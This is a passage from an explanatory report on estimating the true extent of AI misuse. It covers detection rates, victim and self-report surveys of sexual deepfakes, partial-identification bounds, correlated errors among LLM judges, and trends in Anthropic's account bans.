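| Securities fraud lawsuits of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC, the markets regulator | 59 | 52% |

They preferred a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%, which combines the first two measures. New auditors were well placed to find accounting fraud but had little chance of uncovering something like secret price-fixing. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light, and dividing by 0.33 gives an estimated true rate of about 10%. The 2014 draft had estimated that a quarter of fraud was detected and that one in seven companies was committing it. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate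 frauds go undetected, research finds* quotes Dyck's summary that former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as the other companies.

The evidence that the two groups were alike is fairly good. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients never looked worse than other companies. The gap in detected fraud also disappeared in 2004–2006, once the extra scrutiny had faded. The 10% estimate assumes that this scrutiny exposed every fraud. It surely missed some, which the researchers point out makes 10% a minimum. If the new auditors and everyone else found only 60% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate was 20% and about 17% of companies were committing fraud.

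I think the claim of a minimum is weaker than it sounds. The cases were alleged frauds that companies settled out of court, and a company under suspicion may settle a weak case or restate accounts that another company would have left alone. If that inflated the number of cases among Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate was higher than 33%. The 10% figure also depends on applying a detection rate for accounting fraud to all securities fraud. Using the 47% detection rate measured for those lawsuits instead would give a true rate of about 7%.

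This design studies real offenders rather than the artificial cases of a seeded test. But its detection rate applies to a particular time and group. Among smaller companies, the detection rate for securities fraud lawsuits was 29% instead of 47%. Companies that commit fraud today also know about Enron and may hide their fraud differently. An AI provider could do something similar by choosing accounts at random and searching their past activity much more thoroughly than usual, without announcing it beforehand. That would be close to a random audit, and offenders could adapt once they heard about it.

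### A detector that reports nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured how many faults an automated quality check caught in a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The faults were software defects, such as adding drinks the customer had not ordered, not misuse, but the same statistics apply. Human reviewers read the conversations to find what the check had missed. In one batch it caught two of nine recurring faults. In another batch of 100 conversations it flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Across all batches it caught about 18%.

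The language model that judged the conversations had flagged many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check did not use these notes and failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A seeded test of the model alone would therefore have greatly overstated the detection rate. To correct a published count, testers have to measure every step between the act and the count, including human review.

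The human reviewers also missed faults. When two of them independently read the same 80 conversations, one found faults in 15 and the other in 9, and 8 of those conversations were the same. Nearly all the disagreements came from real faults that one reviewer had overlooked. A detection rate measured against one person's labels will be too high if the detector also misses what that person missed.

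Zhang and colleagues then tried the Rogan-Gladen formula. If a check with a detection rate of about 20% flags 10% of conversations, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact detection rate and on where the false positive rate falls between 0% and 5%. They offered this only as a rough illustration, because they had not measured the false positive rate and had calculated the detection rate from recurring faults instead of conversations.

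The formula fails for the batch with no flags. Its numerator is zero minus the false positive rate, so the estimate is zero or less, although the reviewers had found 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a detector that flags nothing can't put a limit on the true rate unless someone collects independent data. A reliable detection rate could serve as that data. If the check were known to catch 20% of faulty conversations, then 100 conversations without a flag would mean, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 15% were faulty. But this check had caught none of the 23 known defects, so its detection rate could have been zero, in which case it would have flagged nothing however common the faults were.

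## The view that people should be asked directly

The simplest way to estimate misuse may be to ask a random sample of people what has happened to them or what they have done. Someone who finds a fake nude image of herself online knows about it whether or not a detector flagged it, and so does the person who made it. A survey doesn't require access to a provider's logs, and it can cover every provider at once, along with the open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

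In *victim surveys*, people report what others have done to them, and in *self-report surveys*, they report their own offences. The two can give very different counts of the same events. In 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used an app to make fake nude images of more than 30 girls there, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). A victim survey of the school would have counted more than 30 people, but a self-report survey would have counted only the boys who made the images.

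Some misuse, such as a student handing in an essay that AI wrote, has no victim to interview, so only a self-report survey can measure it. In other cases, surveys can't reach the offenders. A survey of British adults could count the people a Cambodian scam network cheated, but not the scammers.

Many people will admit to offences when asked directly. In the 1940s James Wallerstein and Clement Wyle gave about 1,700 adults, mostly New Yorkers, a list of 49 offences, and 91% admitted to at least one. The sample wasn't random, but probably few of these people had court records.

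### The first national victim survey

In the mid-1960s the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago surveyed 10,000 American households, asking one person in each about crimes against any member in the past year. The President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice's *Crime and Its Impact* (1967) compared the answers with police figures, adjusted to leave out burglaries and thefts from businesses:

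| Offence | Survey rate per 100,000 people | Police rate per 100,000 people | Share of cases that victims did not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 218 | 107 | 35% |
| Burglary | 949 | 300 | 42% |
| Theft of $50 or more | 607 | 267 | 40% |
| Vehicle theft | 206 | 226 | 11% |

In *Criminal Victimization in the United States*, Ennis (1967) found that the survey rate for rape was more than three and a half times the police rate. Nearly half of all crimes with a victim went unreported, most often because victims thought the police couldn't do anything. For consumer fraud, 90% went unreported, which suggests that counting complaints would also miss many AI-assisted scams.

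Unreported cases explain only part of the gap for burglary. Victims said they had reported 58% of burglaries, or about 550 per 100,000 people, but the police figure was 300. The police may have failed to record the other 250. Respondents may also have included burglaries from earlier years, or incidents the police would have classified differently. The survey alone can't separate these explanations.

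The sample was also small for rare crimes. Respondents mentioned one homicide, which gave a rate of 3 per 100,000, so the 10,000 households must have contained about 33,000 people. The estimate for rape is therefore based on about 14 cases.

### What victims misdate, leave out or never learn

People often remember an event as more recent than it was, so someone who lost money to a scam 14 months ago may report it when asked about the past year. If respondents move a tenth of the previous year's events into the past year and forget nothing, the estimate will be 10% too high. The US National Crime Survey, which began in the early 1970s, dealt with this by interviewing the same households every six months. It left each household's first interview out of its estimates and used it to spot events that respondents mentioned again later, which a one-off survey can't do.

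Respondents also leave things out. In the *San Jose Methods Test of Known Crime Victims* (1972), US government researchers chose victims from police files and had interviewers ask them about recent crimes. About 74% of those interviewed mentioned the crime in the file. The share was 90% for burglary but 48% for assault, and only 22% when the offender was a relative. The police already knew about all of these crimes, so victims who have told nobody may be even less willing to tell an interviewer.

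Refusal to take part can matter more than either problem. Suppose 10% of the people invited take part, and 5% of them report being victims. Without an assumption about the other 90%, the true rate among those invited could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%. Weighting the sample by age, sex and region helps only if people who refuse resemble those of the same age, sex and region who agree. Offenders may refuse because they fear the consequences, while victims may be keen to take part because they care about the subject.

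Victims of AI misuse may not know what happened to them. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, asked young Australians whether AI had played a part in their experiences. The researchers point out that a girl will probably know whether a photo of her is real, but may not realise that the person messaging her used AI to sound younger. They counted "don't know" answers as no AI involvement, so their figures for AI are probably too low. A victim survey also misses people who never learn that a classmate altered their picture and kept it to himself, and people who still believe that a scammer was a friend.

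### Hiding the answer from the interviewer

Offenders have a reason to lie. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, which lets them answer truthfully without revealing that they offended. Each respondent privately spins a pointer that lands on "I have made a sexual deepfake of someone" with probability *p*, and otherwise on "I have never made a sexual deepfake of someone". The respondent says only whether the statement is true, and the interviewer never learns which statement it was.

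Let *r* be the true rate. Offenders answer yes when they get the first statement, and everyone else answers yes when they get the second, so

share answering yes = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

This is the counting identity with a detection rate of *p* and a false positive rate of 1 − *p*, so the Rogan-Gladen formula gives

**r = (share answering yes + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)**

If *p* is 0.7 and 34% of people answer yes, the rate is (0.34 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.4, or 10%. A yes reveals little about any one person, since only about 21% of those who answer yes are offenders.

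This method is less precise than a direct question. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies the sampling error by 2.5, and the randomness in the answers adds more. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching that precision would take more than 15,000 respondents. Moving *p* closer to 0.5 protects respondents better but widens the margin further, and at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information.

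Whether randomised response is worth using depends on how common the behaviour is. If 10% of people have done something and half of them deny it, a direct question gives an estimate of 5%, which is 5 points too low. Randomised response does slightly better, because its typical sampling error is less than 4 points. If only 3% have done it and half of them deny it, the direct question is wrong by 1.5 points, and randomised response does worse.

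A *list experiment* hides the answer in a total. Researchers split respondents at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the other sees the same four plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. The estimated rate is

**average count in the five-item group − average count in the four-item group**

If the averages are 1.9 and 1.8, the rate is 10%. Respondents find this easier than a spinner, but the harmless items add a lot of noise. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, then 1,000 respondents give a margin of about 12 points, and a 2-point margin would take nearly 40,000. The method also fails to protect anyone who has to count all five statements, because a count of five reveals the misuse.

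Both methods assume that people follow the instructions. If 5% of respondents to the spinner question answer at random, the estimate rises from 10% to 12%, because random answers pull it towards 50%. If that 5% instead say no whatever the pointer shows, because yes feels like an admission, the estimate falls to about 6%. In the list experiment, people who pick a number at random average 2 on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one, so they also push the estimate upwards.

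### Tests on people whose behaviour is known

Researchers can test these methods by questioning people whose offences they already know about. Peter van der Heijden and colleagues (2000) interviewed Dutch people whom the authorities had caught committing benefit fraud, without telling them that the researchers knew. When asked directly, 19% admitted it on a computer and 25% face to face. With two versions of randomised response, 43% and 49% did, so more than half still denied it under the best method.

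In *Asking Sensitive Questions*, Felix Wolter and Peter Preisendörfer (2013) surveyed people whom German courts had convicted of minor offences. About 60% admitted their conviction under randomised response and 58% when asked directly, a difference that could be due to chance. Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2005) combined six studies that had checked individual answers and found that 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response, compared with 49% for other methods.

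The Dutch and German studies questioned only guilty people, so every yes was correct, and a method that made people say yes at random would have looked like an improvement. Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann included innocent people too in *More Is Not Always Better* (2018). They had 6,505 online participants play dice games in which the researchers could detect cheating, then asked the players whether they had cheated. None of the indirect methods beat a direct question overall. One of them was the *crosswise model*, in which respondents say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same or different. The crosswise model exposed more of the cheats, but it also wrongly counted a substantial number of honest players as cheats, an error that a study of only guilty people would have missed.

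Indirect methods did better in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016), where Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a referendum on abortion. Direct questions considerably understated the no vote compared with the official result. A list experiment came closer, and randomised response closer still. But well over a third of voters were on each side, so random answers would have distorted the estimates only a little. They would distort an estimate a great deal if the true rate were 1%.

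### Surveys of sexual deepfakes

Surveys have measured few kinds of AI misuse. The best-covered kind is probably sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people. But the research review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* found few estimates of how common they are, partly because studies often combine deepfakes with other abuse of sexual images.

Several newer surveys ask about AI separately. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, describes Rebecca Umbach and colleagues' survey of adults in three countries. Education Week (2025) reported on a survey by Thorn, a child-safety organisation. Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, surveyed teenagers in late 2025. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, surveyed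 Americans of the same ages in January 2025.

| Survey | Who answered | Said they had made such content | Said they were depicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, reported by Hedrih | 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US | 3.2% (includes sharing and threats to share) | – |
| Thorn, reported by Education Week | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | 2% | 6% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17 | 8% | about 5% (had seen AI sexual content of themselves) |
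| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | 55% | 36% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | 1,894 Australians aged 16–18 | – | 1.7% (someone shared an image without consent, and AI was involved) |

The Australian figure combines two results. Of all respondents, 6.4% said that someone had shared sexual images of them without consent, and 26% of those said AI was involved. The 26% is based on only about 120 people and has a 95% interval of 17% to 35%.

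The difference in questions can't explain why Steel found seven times as many makers as Common Sense Media. Steel asked about naked images, including ones that teenagers made of themselves. Common Sense Media used a broader definition that also included pictures of people in revealing clothes, and it ran its survey ten months later, when the tools were easier to find.

Parents' refusals could explain the gap. Steel's survey let parents read the questions first, and only 967 of 9,098 agreed to let their child take part. If none of the other parents' children had made such an image, the rate across all the families would be 55% of 10.6%, or about 6%. Nobody knows whether the families who agreed differed that much from the rest. Careless answers are a less likely explanation. Respondents chose from five options, four of which counted as having made an image, so someone answering at random would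 be counted as a maker 80% of the time. Even so, about two-thirds of the sample would have had to answer at random for a true rate of 8% to show up as 55%, and Steel had removed people who answered suspiciously fast or gave the same answer throughout.

Steel calls the figures for victims a lower bound because they leave out images that adults made. That would be right for a representative sample, but if the families who agreed to take part were unusual, the true rate could be far lower, and the other surveys suggest that it is.

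People who commission a survey can also be more confident in it than the people who ran it. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* describes a survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales as nationally representative and reports that 21% admitted viewing a sexual deepfake. Crest Advisory, which carried out the survey, warned that its design made it inappropriate to generalise the results to the wider population. Still, the 21% is close to the 18% of adults who told Umbach and colleagues that they had deliberately viewed one.

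Repeating survey questions should show a trend, but only if the samples are comparable. Cubitt and colleagues reused questions from a 2021 Australian survey. The proportion of respondents who said someone had shared sexual images of them without consent fell from 7.6% to 6.4%, and the proportion who said an adult had asked them for sexual talk or images fell from 17.7% to 11.3%. They attribute the differences to sampling and describe the results as consistent with 2021. The second fall is too large to be due to chance alone, so either the samples differed in some important way or the behaviour declined. The questions also cover the whole of childhood, so the results would be slow to show anything new.

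These rates imply far more cases than institutions record. The US has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, and 8% of that is about 1.7 million. OpenAI's 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 cover users of all ages worldwide. The two figures measure different things, because OpenAI also reports people who upload existing abuse images, and the survey includes some legal content. Teenagers also make many of these images with apps unconnected to OpenAI.

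Few cases reach anyone who counts them. Among American teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 30% told Common Sense Media that they typically report it to the platform. In the 2021 Australian survey, 64% of people whose images had been shared told someone, and about half of these told a friend first.

### Misuse too rare for a survey

Suppose one person in 10,000 has used AI to write malware, and researchers ask 10,000 people about it. They should find one real case. But if 1% of respondents answer carelessly and half of those tick yes, the survey will also contain 50 false cases. The estimate will be 0.51%, about 50 times too high. If the true rate doubles, the number of yes answers will go from 51 to 52. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of false cases grows in proportion.

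John Ahlquist, Kenneth Mayer and Simon Jackman (2014) used list experiments to estimate how many people had voted under someone else's name in the 2012 US election. They ran the same kind of experiment on abduction by extraterrestrials. The share of people who seemed to admit to voter impersonation was statistically indistinguishable from the share who seemed to report an abduction.

Researchers can ask a question to which nobody can truthfully say yes, such as whether someone has used an AI product that doesn't exist. The share who say yes gives a rough false positive rate that researchers can subtract, as in the Rogan-Gladen formula. In the malware example, they would subtract about 50 from about 51, and chance alone can move each number by about 14 in either direction. Attention checks remove some careless respondents, but not those who read the question properly and say yes as a joke.

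Some offenders will never answer a survey. Members of a state hacking unit, for example, don't join online panels and would have no reason to tell the truth if they did. Researchers can survey the organisations that such units attack, but those organisations can report only the intrusions they noticed and will seldom know whether the attackers used AI.

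## The view that the total can only be bounded

Suppose a provider has confirmed 1,000 cases of misuse. If it catches half of all misuse, the total is 2,000, and if it catches a twentieth, the total is 20,000. Its files would hold the same 1,000 cases either way, so it can't tell from them which total is right. People who hold this view think the other methods mostly get a single figure by assuming something nobody can check, such as that planted cases are as hard to find as real ones. They would rather report every total consistent with the evidence.

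Economists call this approach *partial identification*. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however much data of the same kind is collected. If the provider confirmed 100,000 cases instead of 1,000, the total would be between 200,000 and 2 million, and the largest possible total would still be ten times the smallest. An ordinary margin of error covers only statistical imprecision, which is how two analyses of the same 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery could produce 95% intervals that didn't overlap.

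Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, began developing the method in 1989 with the problem of missing answers. In the earlier example of a survey in which 10% of people took part and 5% of those reported being victims, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%. In general,

**answered share × rate among them ≤ true rate ≤ answered share × rate among them + unanswered share**

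The gap between the two limits is the share of people who didn't answer, which here is 90 percentage points. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow the gap if 90% of them still didn't answer.

To narrow the range, the analyst has to assume something about the missing cases. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. He therefore recommends starting with assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute, then adding stronger ones and showing what each contributes.

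### Narrowing the range step by step

Suppose the provider has 10 million accounts. Its reviewers checked 5,000 flagged accounts, confirmed misuse in 1,000 and cleared the other 4,000.

| Assumption added | Smallest total | Largest total |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers judged all 5,000 accounts correctly | 1,000 | 9,996,000 |
| Misuse is no more common among unchecked accounts than among checked ones | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
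| The detection rate is between 5% and 50% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| The detection rate is between 15% and 25% | 4,000 | about 6,700 |

The second assumption is fairly safe, because the reviewers checked accounts that looked suspicious. The third needs some evidence about the detector, perhaps from seeded tests under easy and hard conditions. The fourth would need a seeded test that closely resembles real misuse. Someone who doubts that such a test exists can reject the last row and still use the one above it.

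Combining separate pieces of evidence can also narrow the range. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If the chance is the same for all three groups, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The first doctor's range is the narrowest but does not affect the result. The provider could similarly narrow the range of 2,000 to 20,000. If a random sample of 3,000 accounts contained no misuse, the total would be at most about 10,000 at 95% confidence. If Chao's lower bound from overlapping lists were 4,000, the range would shrink to 4,000 to 10,000. If the ranges had no values in common, at least one assumption would be wrong, or the sample unlucky.

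*Partial identification of the dark figure of crime* (2024) applied the method to the Crime Survey for England and Wales, allowing for people who misreport what happened to them. The dark figure, as a proportion, was between 0 and 0.774 under the weakest assumptions and between 0.351 and 0.411 under the strongest. The paper gives 0.31 to 0.51 as a credible range, which allows for 25% misreporting but assumes that nobody reports a crime that didn't happen. That assumption would be unsafe for rare AI misuse, where careless answers can outnumber true ones.

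### When even the direction is unknown

Suppose the provider's confirmed cases double from 1,000 to 2,000. If it knows only that its detection rate was between 5% and 50% in each year, the total was 2,000 to 20,000 in the first year and 4,000 to 40,000 in the second. Misuse could have fallen by as much as 80% or grown as much as twentyfold.

Those extremes require the detection rate to have risen from 5% to 50%, or fallen from 50% to 5%, within a year. Suppose instead that it could at most have halved or tripled. The trend formula divides the ratio of counts by the ratio of detection rates, which gives 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 if the rate halved and 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 if it tripled. Misuse may have quadrupled or fallen by a third, so even the direction of the change is unknown.

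The formula implies that misuse grew if the detection rate less than doubled, and fell if it more than doubled. Running the old detector on both years' data can help show which happened, even if the provider doesn't know either year's detection rate.

Analysts can also make a range too wide by ignoring how the unknowns are connected. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows this for medical tests whose error rates are known only as ranges. The evidence often rules out some combinations of detection rate and false positive rate, so letting the two vary separately gives a wider range for prevalence than necessary.

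### Infections in the spring of 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments knew how many people had tested positive, but they had tested very few, mostly those with symptoms. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) used these counts to calculate ranges for the share of people infected. New York had tested about 1.7% of its population by 6 April. With no assumption about the people not tested, the range was more than 98 percentage points wide. *Evaluating Policies Early in a Pandemic* (2020) described such ranges as "essentially uninformative".

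Manski and Molinari then assumed that positive results were correct, that 10% to 40% of people with negative results were infected anyway, and that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones. The range became 0.8% to 64.5% for New York and 0.3% to 51% for Italy. The Italian range still showed that the country's reported death rate was misleading, because 12.5% of Italians with confirmed infections had died, but at most 8.6% of all infected Italians could have died.

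*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) made different assumptions about who got tested. Its ranges ruled out the possibility, seriously discussed at the time, that COVID-19 was only about as deadly as flu.

The New York figures also show that the most useful measurement depends on what the analyst assumes. With no assumption about untested people, a perfect test would have narrowed the range by less than two percentage points. The test's accuracy mattered much more once Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. Under that assumption, knowing that only 10% of people with negative results were infected would have lowered New York's upper limit from 64.5% to about 47%.

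### Bounds from several language models

Providers can have several language models label the same messages. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) asked what can be learned about the true rate from these labels when the models may make the same mistakes.

There is a proof that the models' labels alone reveal nothing about the true rate of misuse. Suppose three models all flag the same 2% of messages. They may have found the misuse, or they may be reacting to something unrelated, such as swearing, and flagging 2% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones. In the second case, the labels would look the same whether the true rate was 0%, 50% or 100%. Assuming that harmful messages get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, because they could still get equally many. Without stronger assumptions, a method that always reports an interval,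 and whose interval contains the true rate 95% of the time, would have to report "0% to 100%" for at least 90% of samples.

Evidence of the models' accuracy from outside the data does help. Suppose tests show that a model's detection rate is at least *d* and its false positive rate at most *f*. The true rate is highest if every flag is correct and the model catches only a share *d* of real cases. It is lowest if the model catches everything and wrongly flags a share *f* of innocent cases. This gives

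**(flagged rate − f) ÷ (1 − f) ≤ true rate ≤ flagged rate ÷ d**

Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts had already judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. It caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 12.9% of the rest, which gives a range of 49.7% to 70.7% for the toxic share.

| Labels used | Range for the toxic share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.7–70.7% |
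| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.1–73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 15.6–78.9% |
| All three, kept separate | 49.7–70.7% |
| All three, allowing for uncertainty about their error rates | 46.8–74.4% |
| Only the number of models that flagged each response | 34.8–73.1% |

Adding the two weaker models didn't narrow GPT-4's range. Counting votes nearly doubled the range's width, because it gave a vote from Claude-2 the same weight as one from GPT-4. For another 28,194 responses, only the vote counts had survived, and the range was 55.4% to 100%. A provider that uses several classifiers should therefore store each one's result separately.

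The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct answer for GPT-4, 65%, but only because its error rates came from the same 1,000 responses. The range is more useful on new data, where an analyst may trust only that detection is at least as accurate as measured. The range can be very wide when misuse is rare. For the provider that flagged 11,990 of its 10 million accounts, a detection rate of at least 20% and a false positive rate of at most 0.1% put the total between about 2,000 and 60,000. If the false positive rate could be as high as 0.12%, the lower limit is zero. If reviewers checked the flags and found that 2,000 were correct, the range would narrow to between 2,000 and 10,000.

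### Why agreement between models proves little

The three models all missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses in that test. If their mistakes had been independent, the overlap would have been only about 4.5% (0.205 × 0.338 × 0.655).

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, when independent mistakes would have produced less than one such case. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, *ρ*, into a number of independent votes:

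**effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × ρ)**

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 give about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found about 2.6 effective votes from 21 model configurations. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using different companies' models helped only somewhat.

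More accurate models can make even more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The errors of leading models and smaller open-weight ones correlated at only 0.07. A weaker but different model may therefore reveal more of what a strong model misses than a second strong model would.

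For the same reason, two similar classifiers would make poor lists for capture-recapture, and the estimated total would be too low.

### Whether a wide range is any use

When Manski presented some of his early results in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) quotes this as a typical reaction. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 he thought its error limits were too large to be useful. *Are dark number estimates of crime feasible and useful?* (Ferwerda, 2023) describes a similar disagreement about hidden crime, in which policymakers ask for totals that academics doubt anyone can estimate.

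Manski considered several defences of single figures. One is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but he found little evidence that this is true of people in general. Another is that a single figure simplifies decisions, which he accepted, but he pointed out that it may also make them worse. In his *Acceptance speech* (2026) for a Frontiers of Knowledge award, he argued that false certainty also hides the value of further research.

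A wide range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the provider, whose total is between 2,000 and 20,000 cases a year, is considering a new team that would prevent half of all misuse, and each case does $200 of harm. The team would prevent between $200,000 and $2 million of harm a year, so it is worth hiring if it costs $150,000 and not if it costs $3 million, wherever the true total falls in that range.

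The team costs $1 million and is worth hiring only if there are more than 10,000 cases, so a range of 2,000 to 20,000 doesn't settle the question. Manski favours a rule called *minimax regret*, which chooses the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Hiring the team would waste $800,000 if there were only 2,000 cases. Not hiring it would cost $1 million if there were 20,000, so hiring is the better choice under this rule. But someone who thought every detection rate from 5% to 50% was equally likely would expect about 5,100 cases and wouldn't hire the team. Hausman's client has a point, because the range alone doesn't determine which rule to use. The minimax rule also depends heavily on the upper limit of 20,000, and therefore on the guess that the detection rate is at least 5%.

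The range does help the provider decide what to measure next. If the provider learned that its detection rate was at least 10%, the total could be no more than 10,000, and it could decide against the team. Learning that the rate was at most 25% would only raise the lower limit to 4,000, which wouldn't be enough to decide. The provider should therefore concentrate on the kinds of misuse its detector is most likely to miss.

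Sometimes an analyst should decline to give a total, or even a range. An upper limit requires a defensible minimum for the detection rate, and choosing 5% because it sounds cautious doesn't provide one. If nobody has tested the detector, a provider that has reliably confirmed 1,000 cases can say that there were at least 1,000 and that it doesn't know the maximum. Discord's count of bans couldn't serve even as a minimum for misuse, because it included thousands of innocent users. If the cases mix accounts with messages, or follow different definitions of misuse, there is no meaningful total to estimate.

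Before they see the results, analysts studying a provider's bans or a database of AI incidents can decide when they will withhold a figure. This makes it harder to publish a range only when its upper limit is dramatic. Trends also need such a rule. If a provider's count of caught cases doubled but true misuse could have changed by a factor of 0.67 to 4, the provider shouldn't announce a rise, because misuse may have fallen.

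## Whether more bans and reports mean more misuse

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the half-year before. Whether misuse of Claude grew anything like as much depends on what else changed in those months, and outsiders know only part of that. Anthropic publishes its bans, the appeals against them and the appeals that succeed every six months:

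| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

### Why Anthropic's bans rose

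The most obvious explanation is that Claude gained users. Anthropic doesn't publish how many accounts it has, but its revenue gives a rough idea of how fast use grew. The company took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the same half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Revenue rose 14-fold while bans rose 16.5-fold, so bans per dollar of revenue rose by only about 18%. This suggests that misuse grew along with the business.

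The half-yearly figures fit this explanation much less well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives revenue of $1.38 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and its other figures imply $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026. If fourth-quarter revenue fell between those two, revenue for the second half of 2025 was $2.8 billion to $6.1 billion. That was 2.4 to 5.3 times the revenue of the previous six months, while bans only doubled. In the next six months, revenue grew by a factor of 2.7 to 5.9 and bans by a factor of 7.9. Bans grew more slowly than revenue in the first period and faster in the second, so something other than business growth probably changed in 2026.

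Revenue is also a poor measure of exposure here. Free accounts bring in no revenue, and a business can spend ten times as much without opening a new account. Growth can't explain the 37% fall in bans between late 2024 and early 2025 either, since Anthropic is very unlikely to have been losing users then.

Repeat sign-ups could explain much of the rise in bans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that some users may return through replacement accounts. If 1.45 million people each lost one account in late 2025, and the same people each lost eight in early 2026, the count would rise to 11.6 million with no new offenders. Anthropic may be able to link many of these accounts through payment details or phone numbers, but it publishes no estimate of how many people or networks are behind the bans.

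Some of the bans may also have little to do with what people asked Claude to do. In the edition for the first half of 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The next edition, from January 2026, added its consumer and commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. Someone who writes harmless code from an unsupported country breaks that policy, and counts the same as someone writing ransomware if misuse is defined as any breach of a provider's rules.

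The longer list appeared when bans doubled, from 690,000 to 1.45 million. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had started counting more kinds of ban or had only described its existing practice more fully. The wording stayed the same for the first half of 2026, so a change in wording can't explain the much larger jump that followed. Stricter enforcement of the regional rule could explain it, because one new way of spotting disguised locations might let Anthropic close millions of accounts at once.

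Better detection of other misuse is just as hard to rule out. By the trend formula, misuse stayed level in early 2026 if Anthropic became 7.9 times as good at catching it. That is possible only if it had been catching less than about 13% before. Anthropic hasn't published a detection rate, so nobody can say whether that was the case. It told investors that it expanded its detection and enforcement systems in August and September 2026, so the next half-yearly count will probably rise even if users' behavior doesn't change.

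### One place where Anthropic separates its detectors

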